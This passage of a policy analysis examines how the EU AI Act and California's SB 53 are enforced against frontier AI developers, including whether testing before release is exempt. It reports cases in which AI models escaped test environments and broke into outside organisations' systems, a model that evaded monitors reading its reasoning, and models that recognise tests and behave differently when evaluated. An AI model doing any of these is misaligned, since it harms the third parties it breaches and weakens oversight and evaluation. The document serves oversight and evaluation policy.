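### Could federal law override SB 53?

*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) listed SB 53 among California's current laws as of 17 November 2026. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, meaning that Congress has replaced or blocked the state's rules.

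Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court, according to CSIS. In June 2026, Roll Call covered a bipartisan House draft that would preempt state laws for three years (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In September, Stan (2026) described a Senate draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

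If Congress preempted state laws such as SB 53 without imposing a publication duty of its own, the EU rules would still apply to American companies selling in Europe, but the public would have to rely on the chapter's weaker rule on summaries and on whatever companies chose to publish.

California may instead make its law stricter. In an executive order on 18 September 2026, Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, expanded incident reporting and other measures. Independent verification would bring California's law closer to the chapter.

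### Do the two laws duplicate each other?

Lehane's letter was right that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". The Code and SB 53 overlap on frameworks, security and the assessment of weapons risks. Making a company write two documents on these would achieve little, but companies don't have to write two, as OpenAI has shown.

Lehane's remedy went much further than the problem required, since a company could have satisfied California just by signing the Code. Californians would have lost the right to read the company's framework, and the state would have lost its reports on internal use. He also argued that national bodies are better equipped to run sensitive safety tests. This is probably true, but it isn't a strong objection to SB 53, which doesn't require the state to test any models.

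Others argue the opposite, that the two laws contribute to a shared minimum. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, including SB 53 and the chapter, and found an "emerging global baseline" of four measures: a safety framework, public disclosure of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It attributes the similarity mainly to the same companies and experts taking part in several processes, rather than to California copying Europe. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's 2026 report on implementing SB 53, is a small example, since Ziosi, who co-wrote it, was also a vice-chair for the EU chapter.

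The baseline is a fair description of the subjects both regimes cover, but it is much less useful as a minimum level of safety. California requires public disclosure, while the chapter requires it only under certain conditions. Risk assessment under the chapter can take months of work with outside testers, while SB 53 lets the company choose the method and depth. Two companies could both meet the baseline even if one did a thorough assessment and the other did a brief one that it accurately described in its framework.

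Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The EU's AI Office receives far better evidence, including material that could reveal a breach of a company's published framework, but EU confidentiality rules limit what it can share.

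New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 build on California's SB 53. They use the same thresholds and definition of risk, and from 1 January 2027 both will require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. METR points out that these auditors will check whether a company followed its own procedures and published the required documents, but won't have to test whether its models are safe.

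## How are the duties enforced, and do they cover unreleased models?

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers, test their models, require safeguards, order a model off the EU market and impose fines. In its public accounts up to late November, the European Commission mentions only demands for information, including to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such tests, because it exempts research and development before a model's release. The exemption applies most clearly to a model that is never used outside the laboratory, and least clearly to one that the company already relies on to serve customers.

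### The AI Office's powers

The Act sets out five main powers, with conditions on when the AI Office can use them.

| Power | What the AI Office can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | When it needs them to check compliance |
| Evaluate a model | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code | When the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
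| Require measures | Tell the provider to comply or to reduce a risk | For risk reduction, after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall | Tell the provider to limit the model's availability in the EU or remove it | When necessary and appropriate |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, ignores a request, refuses access or gives misleading answers |

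The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. For the start-up described earlier, with €20 million in turnover, the limit would be €15 million, or three-quarters of a year's sales.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation. According to the European Commission, people who work with providers can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel.

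The European Commission lists restriction, withdrawal and recall of models among its powers. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer and member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, was therefore wrong about the law when he told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. But he is right that the AI Office depends heavily on fines, because it has to tell the provider to remove the model, and a fine is the main sanction if the provider refuses. Scannell also points out that removing a model from the market may achieve little if people can still find it on the internet.

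In an interview for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raises another problem, which is that a provider can respond to an order by saying it has fixed the fault, or has shut down the model and now uses a different one. He would like regulators to specify what they could require to prevent the next incident, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has solved the safety problem.

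### Dialogue before enforcement

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which the Commission calls "a first tool of choice". In these dialogues, AI Office staff discuss with a provider how the provider assesses and reduces systemic risk. The Commission expected to continue and perhaps intensify them after August, and to use its formal powers where the dialogues were not enough.

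Dialogue is a reasonable way to begin because many of the chapter's requirements depend on words such as "appropriate", and a provider can ask what the AI Office expects before spending months on the wrong test. But a company risks little by giving an incomplete answer in an informal discussion, whereas an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request can lead to a fine.

The Commission sent the first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Most of these companies probably did not have to answer questions about systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright,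 but had asked only some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Mätzler similarly writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that some providers had not received the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A company that cooperates can therefore avoid a formal request, at least at first.

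Virkkunen described the requests again in speeches on 9 and 14 October, which Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported. Together with her earlier interview, they show three topics:

- **Security:** how providers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how they protect their physical infrastructure, and whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of.
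- **External evaluation:** how much access outside testers get, and what the provider does with their recommendations.
- **Monitoring:** how the provider tracks what people do with a model after release.

All three correspond to parts of the chapter, and a provider can answer them mostly with facts that the AI Office can check. As Virkkunen described them, none concerns the harder question of how a provider decides what level of risk is acceptable.

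A company that ignores a request does not face an immediate fine. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request, and can fine the company if it fails to answer that one.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, according to Foo (2026).

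In early September, news emerged of another case, in which OpenAI's models had targeted a German website. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a test. Soares also says that OpenAI failed to submit a report required under the AI Act after an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, which hosts software for the Ruby programming language.

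*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that by mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In the clearest known case of voluntary cooperation falling short, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, confirms that the AI Office asked the two companies about:

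- every instance in which a model had broken out of containment;
- whether any of these had affected the EU;
- what they had changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices as a result.

The request for every instance is the most useful of these, because a company that had disclosed only its worst incident would now have to list the others or risk a fine for an incomplete answer. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) by Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute.

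The Commission's November update mentions no fine and no finding that either company broke the Act. That month, three civil society groups and others urged the Commission in an open letter to EU leaders to follow its requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

Fines for the summer's best-known incidents would be hard to justify, whatever the Commission learns from its requests. The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. It had also promised leniency during that earlier period to signatories that had not fully implemented the Code, which both companies have signed. The Commission would have a stronger case over a later incident, a misleading answer to its requests, or a failure to fix the weaknesses that the earlier incidents exposed.

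### Does the Act cover testing before release?

The case for saying no starts with the kind of law the AI Act is. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it to Soares as "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market. From there, the argument has three steps:

1. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before release.
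2. The duties in Article 55 apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model outside the definition cannot be one of these.
3. A company therefore has no duties under Article 55 for an unreleased model. If it signed the Code, it promised to assess risks during development, but the Commission cannot fine it for breaking the Code as such.

The opposing case relies on the duties themselves:

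1. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release or use.
2. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will reach the compute threshold, which can happen before training is complete. The Act therefore does not ignore a model until release.
3. The chapter fills in what a provider should do in the meantime, such as running quick tests at set trigger points and halting development if the risk is unacceptable.

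The Commission supports this second position. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Its complaint that OpenAI had not reported the RubyGems incident makes sense only if the reporting duty can apply to incidents during testing.

The word "development" in Article 55 helps the Commission less than it first appears to, because a risk can stem from development and cause harm only after release. For example, a company might train a model on data that teaches it to deceive people, and the deception might begin only once customers use it. If Article 55 concerns risks of that kind, it does not conflict with the research exemption.

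The notification rule is better evidence, because it clearly applies before release. But lawmakers could have wanted providers to tell the regulator about a model before release without also requiring them to make it safe by then. The chapter and the Commission's guidelines are even weaker evidence, since neither is binding law and the Commission had a large part in both.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines this as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the law. If an AI agent accidentally escapes a simulation during a test and breaks into a real company, the incident fits this definition poorly, because the developer meant to keep the test inside the simulation.

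It would be more convincing to argue that a hacking exercise on an isolated network is research, but that entering a stranger's network is not part of the exercise, even if the exercise led to it. Uuk made a similar argument when he told MLex that the Act "cannot be read as creating a regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts operating in the real world.

The two positions can be partly reconciled for a model that is eventually released. The exemption could suspend the duties until release, when the provider would have to show that it assessed the risks properly throughout development. A company that did no testing until the last week could not show this. The AI Office could examine the model's whole history, but only after release, which would be too late to prevent an accident during training.

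The exemption's wording is clearer for a model that has never been on the market, but the Commission's reading better serves the purpose of preventing large-scale harm. A court could reasonably choose either reading. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the law would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad. He argued that the risk arises when a technology becomes available, rather than when a company offers it to the public.

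It is also unclear which models count as unreleased. MLex describes the models in the Hugging Face incident as unreleased, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included OpenAI's flagship model, Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI could not easily argue that it was testing Sol before release. The Commission also treats all versions built on one pre-training run as the same model, so an experimental version of a released model would already be on the market too. The exemption would then mostly apply to models from new pre-training runs.

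### A model that stays inside the company

If the exemption covers everything before release, it might permanently cover a powerful new model that a developer trains from scratch and decides not to sell. The Commission does not accept this, and told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Lagodinsky replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

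Under one of the Act's recitals, the duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Internal use could therefore trigger the duties if it is essential to serving customers or affects people's rights. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret a law.

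| How the developer uses Cedar | If the exemption prevails | If the duties cover the whole lifecycle |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it in isolation, with a release planned | No duties until release | Duties from the start of pre-training |
| Lets its researchers use it to design experiments, with no release planned | No duties | Unclear, because a "provider" is a company that places a model on the market |
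| Uses it to answer paying customers' support requests | Duties probably apply, because this is no longer research | Duties apply |
| Tests it in isolation, but Cedar breaks out and copies a hospital's patient records | No duties, if the exemption extends to accidents | Duties probably apply, because Cedar has affected people's rights |

The second row is the most important for systemic risk. A model that designs experiments could speed up the company's work on still more powerful models, and it might have access to the company's code, computers and security systems. If it escaped human control, it could harm people even though it was never for sale. Yet the Commission's legal argument is weakest here, because Cedar has no customers and has not yet harmed anyone.

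The company could argue that Cedar's research is not essential to any product. The AI Office could reply that the research produces the models the company sells. If that made the research essential, almost any useful work inside an AI company would be too, and the recital's exception for internal processes would cover little. A narrower test would be whether the company could still provide its current product if it switched Cedar off. It could if Cedar only designed experiments, but perhaps not if Cedar ran the filters that protect the product from misuse.

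Location makes the case in the second row even harder. The Act applies to models on the EU market, so if Cedar ran only on American servers for American staff, the Commission would have to explain how Cedar had reached that market. A break-in at a European hospital would clearly connect Cedar to the EU, but only after the harm had occurred.

The strongest powers would also be less useful, because the AI Office could not withdraw Cedar from the market if nobody outside the company had access to it. It could instead try to require safeguards, such as isolating Cedar from the internet. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a company that believed the exemption applied could refuse access and challenge any resulting fine in court. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by explicitly requiring large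 developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use.

The Product Liability Directive, an EU law on compensation for damage from defective products, might apply as well as the AI Act, as Gori mentioned to Soares. It gives manufacturers a possible defence if they never meant the product to leave their control. Gori questions whether an AI company should be able to rely on not having wanted the accident, or whether authorities should examine what it did to prevent one. The question under Article 55 would be similar, so even a claim for damages might depend on how well the company had assessed the risk.

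### Does the AI Office have enough people?

*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that, before enforcement began, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, Stan reported that the unit using the new powers had 36 people, while Fortune reported that the office was adding 38. A New York Times article from late September, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), still reported about 40 staff in the safety unit.

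The reports may count different teams, and they don't show how many of the 38 have started work or where. But 40 is far fewer than the 100 safety staff that a group of experts, with the support of the chapter's drafters, asked for in 2025.

Forty people could evaluate roughly 27 models a year if they did nothing else. This assumes that each works 220 days a year, for a total of 8,800 person-days, and that a proper evaluation takes four people 20 business days for each of the four specified risks, or 320 person-days per model. If reading Model Reports, following up incidents and writing guidance took three-quarters of their time, they could evaluate about seven models a year, while more than fifty models probably exceed the compute threshold.

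The office doesn't need to test every model, because it could concentrate on the newest and most capable ones, and a company that might face a test has a reason to report its results accurately. But with so few tests, the office has to take most of what providers report on trust. The November open letter made the same complaint and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

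Politicians who worked on the Act have also called for stronger enforcement. Brando Benifei, one of its lead negotiators, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

The Scientific Panel adds expertise that the office could not easily hire. Its 60 members include Bengio and Samwald, who chaired two of the groups that drafted the chapter. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission. Its members then helped write the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic.

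The panel can also issue an alert about a model on its own initiative, by simple majority. An alert allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and ask for measures. The panel can seek information too if a third of its members, or 20 people, approve, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. But its members have other jobs, mostly in universities, so they can more easily advise on an evaluation than spend a month carrying one out. The office has appointed one of them, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, as its Lead Scientific Adviser.

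### Evaluators inside the companies

The AI Office is considering embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators would work inside a company for an extended period, with employee-like access to its models, systems, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to propose methods for an online workshop in January 2027.

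An ordinary evaluator tests the version that the company supplies, for as long as the company allows. An evaluator embedded in the company might notice that staff had started using a more powerful model for their own work, or that a monitoring system had been failing for weeks. The Commission asks whether evaluators should have access to internal-only models, training data, monitoring systems, incident records and logs of how the company uses its models. With this access, an evaluator could check whether a company had listed every containment failure, which would be hard for the AI Office to do from Brussels.

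Evaluators who spend months at a company may start to share its staff's assumptions or hope to work there. The Commission therefore raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and imposing "cooling-off periods", presumably before they can take a job with the company. It also asks what evaluators should be able to publish, on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings, and whether their reports should show where redactions affect the conclusions.

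The workshop can't settle whether a company must let evaluators see a model like Cedar. The chapter requires independent testing before release, but it doesn't mention evaluators with an employee's access, and a company that considers its internal models exempt could keep them out. Until a court or EU lawmakers decide how far the exemption goes, embedded evaluation of internal-only models will probably depend on companies' consent.

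## How can the rules keep up with the science of evaluation?

Much of what the chapter requires can change without a rewrite, because signatories must use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", and those methods keep improving. Changing the text takes longer. The Commission has promised to review the Code at least every two years, but by September 2026 its page on the Code mentioned no revision, and no signatory would have to sign a new version. Some problems may outlast both kinds of change. Under the 2025 text, for example, signatories must guard against models that recognise when they are being tested, but the text gives no method that reliably works.

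### A standard that moves with research

The chapter requires state-of-the-art methods for tests, elicitation, risk modelling and risk estimates, and the Framework must also be state of the art. Since the state of the art means the forefront of research, a newly published method can raise the standard before any company has adopted it. "Best practice" changes later, once providers accept the new method as the best.

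The definition requires the state of the art to go "beyond best practice". Taken literally, this means that the leading method would no longer be enough once every company adopted it. It makes more sense to treat the leading method as sufficient until someone finds a better one.

New methods can also make compliance cheaper, because recital (f) of the Code supports more efficient alternatives that are at least as safe. For example, if an automated test had reached the same conclusions as human experts on a company's last ten models, the company could argue for using it instead of the experts on the eleventh.

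Other parts of the chapter stay fixed until someone amends them, including the list of four specified risks, the deadlines for reporting incidents and the minimum standard for security. That standard refers to outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with up to €1 million. With AI agents, a group with that budget may soon be able to do much more than ten professionals could in 2025. The company would then have to rely on the vaguer duty to consider "other expected threat actors".

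### How a test goes out of date

Suppose the invented model Alder scored 30% on its hacking tasks, and its Model Report gives 45% as the score at which the argument for release would fail. In February 2028, researchers publish a method in which several copies of a model divide up an attack and check each other's work. They try it on three models similar to Alder.

| Model | Old method | New method |
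|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 43% |
| B | 31% | 48% |
| C | 35% | 51% |

The average gain is 16 points, which would take Alder to 46%. The company hasn't changed Alder, but a material improvement in testing methods is one of the grounds for updating a Model Report.

The company should rerun its tests with the new method. If Alder scores 46%, the company must carry out a full assessment and update the Model Report within a reasonable time. If Alder scores 33%, the old argument probably still holds, and the company should record why. In both cases, it should use the new method, or a better one, on its next model.

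The company might object that the new method needs fifty times as much computing power, which most criminals couldn't afford. Elicitation has to match the attackers in the scenario, so this could be a good answer if they are amateur hackers but would be a poor one if they work for a state.

A company can skip the routine six-monthly update for a model that hasn't changed, so the update might not catch this problem. A better test may therefore affect an older model only if the company notices the research and accepts that it matters.

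The chapter also sets no cut-off date before a release after which a company can ignore new methods. If the researchers published their method a week before Alder's launch, the company couldn't simply say that its tests had been state of the art when it ran them. It could sensibly try the new method quickly and delay the launch if the score rose sharply. But one paper about three models doesn't necessarily establish a new state of the art, and the chapter doesn't specify who decides when the state of the art has changed.

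### Ways to change or clarify the rules

The chapter has no clause on its own review. Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes "as appropriate", particularly in light of emerging standards. The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may propose a streamlined process for updates. The Commission's reasons for an update are new technology, changes in the risks and experience with the Act.

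| Route | Who acts | Who would be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | AI Office | Signatories, who agree to interpret the chapter in line with it; others indirectly |
| Revised Code | AI Office facilitates; companies decide whether to sign | Companies that sign the new text |
| Common rules | Commission | Every provider |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Providers that choose to follow it |

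If the two years run from publication, the first review is due by 10 July 2027. The review does not have to lead to a new text. If it does, and drafting takes nine months as it did the first time, the new version would appear around April 2028, almost three years after the original.

Signatories would then be invited to sign the updated Code. This limits how strict a revision can be, because companies can decline to sign it. The Commission doesn't explain what would happen to a company that kept following the old version. The company could presumably still present its work as evidence of compliance, but that evidence would be weaker wherever the new text had corrected a fault in the old one.

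Issuing guidance is faster than amending the text. The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 clarified who should be responsible for risk without changing the chapter. The AI Office's work on qualifications for outside evaluators could clarify Appendix 3 in the same way.

Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The AI Office announced the taskforce on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Members exchange views, contribute to guidance and discuss new research, and they meet at least once a year (Werner, 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*). They had already met four times by 17 July. At the fourth meeting, the AI Office discussed how information about models' real-world use could complement pre-release tests (CADE, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses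 systemic risks and copyright transparency*).

The taskforce could spread good methods quickly, since companies with better tests can describe them to the others. It could also help companies agree on a weak method, which would then count as best practice. The AI Office could still argue that the method fell short of the state of the art, because the state of the art doesn't depend on what the companies agree on.

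If the Code fell badly behind the science of evaluation, the Commission might still be able to impose the common rules that Article 56 allows when a code is unfinished or inadequate. It is unclear whether the AI Office could reverse its 2025 finding that the Code was adequate.

Article 56, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, seems to set its deadline of 2 August 2025 only for finishing the code. According to the copy of the law in Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice*, the AI Office and the AI Board must also regularly monitor whether codes achieve their objectives, which would be of limited use if they could never act on a bad result. A company could reply that the Act provides for one adequacy assessment, which the Code passed. That reply is the weaker argument, but a court might have to decide.

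### When will there be a harmonised standard?

A harmonised standard covering Article 55 would give companies the presumption of conformity that the Code lacks, but it has no firm date.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, show how long standards can take to develop. The law firm Cooley reports that key standards for these systems were not available in time, so companies couldn't be sure how to show compliance. This was one reason for the amendments adopted in June 2026, which postponed some of the rules.

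Those amendments also require the Commission to request more standards "without undue delay", but in the text published by the Council of the European Union, the request covers the rules for high-risk systems and related product laws, not general-purpose models. So a provider can't use it to estimate when a standard for systemic risk will be ready.

One advantage of waiting for a standard is that, under the Code, the AI Office can object as soon as a test stops being informative. If a standard specified that test, a company that passed it would keep the presumption of conformity until someone revised the standard.

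### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model can tell that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. The chapter's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated, and its definition of deception covers detecting a test and then underperforming.

The problem persists. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings are more worrying together because testers often look in that same reasoning for signs that a model recognises a test. The findings don't show that the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

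Invented figures show how recognition can distort a result. Suppose a model tries to disable monitoring in 1% of runs in which it shows signs of recognising a test, and in 5% of the other runs. If it shows such signs in 70% of runs, the overall rate is:

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2%

The next version behaves the same way in each situation but shows signs of recognition in 90% of runs:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%

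The measured rate has fallen by more than a third, although the model is no safer. In ordinary use, where the model would rarely suspect a test, the rate could be close to 5% for both versions. It could be higher if the model sometimes recognised a test without writing anything about it. The two groups of runs might also differ in other ways, for instance if the tests that looked most artificial also gave the model the least incentive to misbehave.

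Appendix 3 requires companies to minimise deception during tests. A company could make its tests more realistic, compare runs where the model shows signs of recognising the test with runs where it doesn't, or examine the model's internal activity. The requirement is to "minimise" the risk, so a company doesn't breach it just because its model sometimes recognises a test.

The external validity requirement is harder to meet. A company with the figures above couldn't defend 1.4% as its estimate for ordinary use. It should start from 5% and explain why even that might be too low.

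If the best available methods still leave serious doubt, the safety margin has to cover that doubt. A company could therefore run state-of-the-art tests and still lack enough evidence to release its model.

The same problem can be a reason to reopen an old assessment. If a new technique showed that Alder had recognised most of its 2027 tests as tests, that could materially undermine their external validity, which is another ground for updating a Model Report.

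Data from real use, which the taskforce discussed in July, would help because most users aren't testing the model. A company could compare how often Alder disables monitoring in tests and in ordinary work. But the company could collect this data only after release, and it would reveal little about rare disasters. Even if the company found no attempts in 1,000 comparable tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, which could be too high for a model that performs millions of tasks.

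### Open-ended or precise rules?

Suppose the drafters had written a precise rule in July 2025 that a model may mention being tested in no more than 5% of test runs. The AI Office could have checked this easily, but a company could have complied by training its model not to write about tests, even though the model would still recognize them. In Google's small training run, described earlier, the model similarly wrote less about gaming its tasks while gaming them more often.

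A company can't satisfy an open-ended rule by improving one number, but such a rule is harder to enforce. To show that a company's tests were out of date, the AI Office would have to establish what the forefront of research was at the time, and the company could find experts who disagreed. Martino Lena points out that the office has little power over the definitions it uses to enforce the rules, and that these definitions partly depend on providers' own criteria.

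The results are also hard to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the research organisation GovAI, finds that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk. It also finds that they have mostly tested models as ordinary customers would use them and have paid less consistent attention to "trusted access" programmes, which may change the risk.

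Precise rules do less harm when they cover reporting than when they specify which test to use. The AI Office could ask every company to report results separately for runs in which the model showed signs of recognising the test and runs in which it did not, explain how it looked for those signs, and include an older model as a common baseline. Companies could still improve their methods, and the office could see whether a falling rate of misbehaviour came from models behaving better or from models recognising tests more often.

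Dated guidance would be a good place for these details, since the AI Office could replace it without asking every signatory to sign a new Code. Guidance isn't binding law, so a company could still defend a different approach, but it would have to explain why its own figures were at least as informative. The office would also need staff with enough time to follow the research, which would be difficult for a safety unit of about 40 people that also has to enforce the rules.
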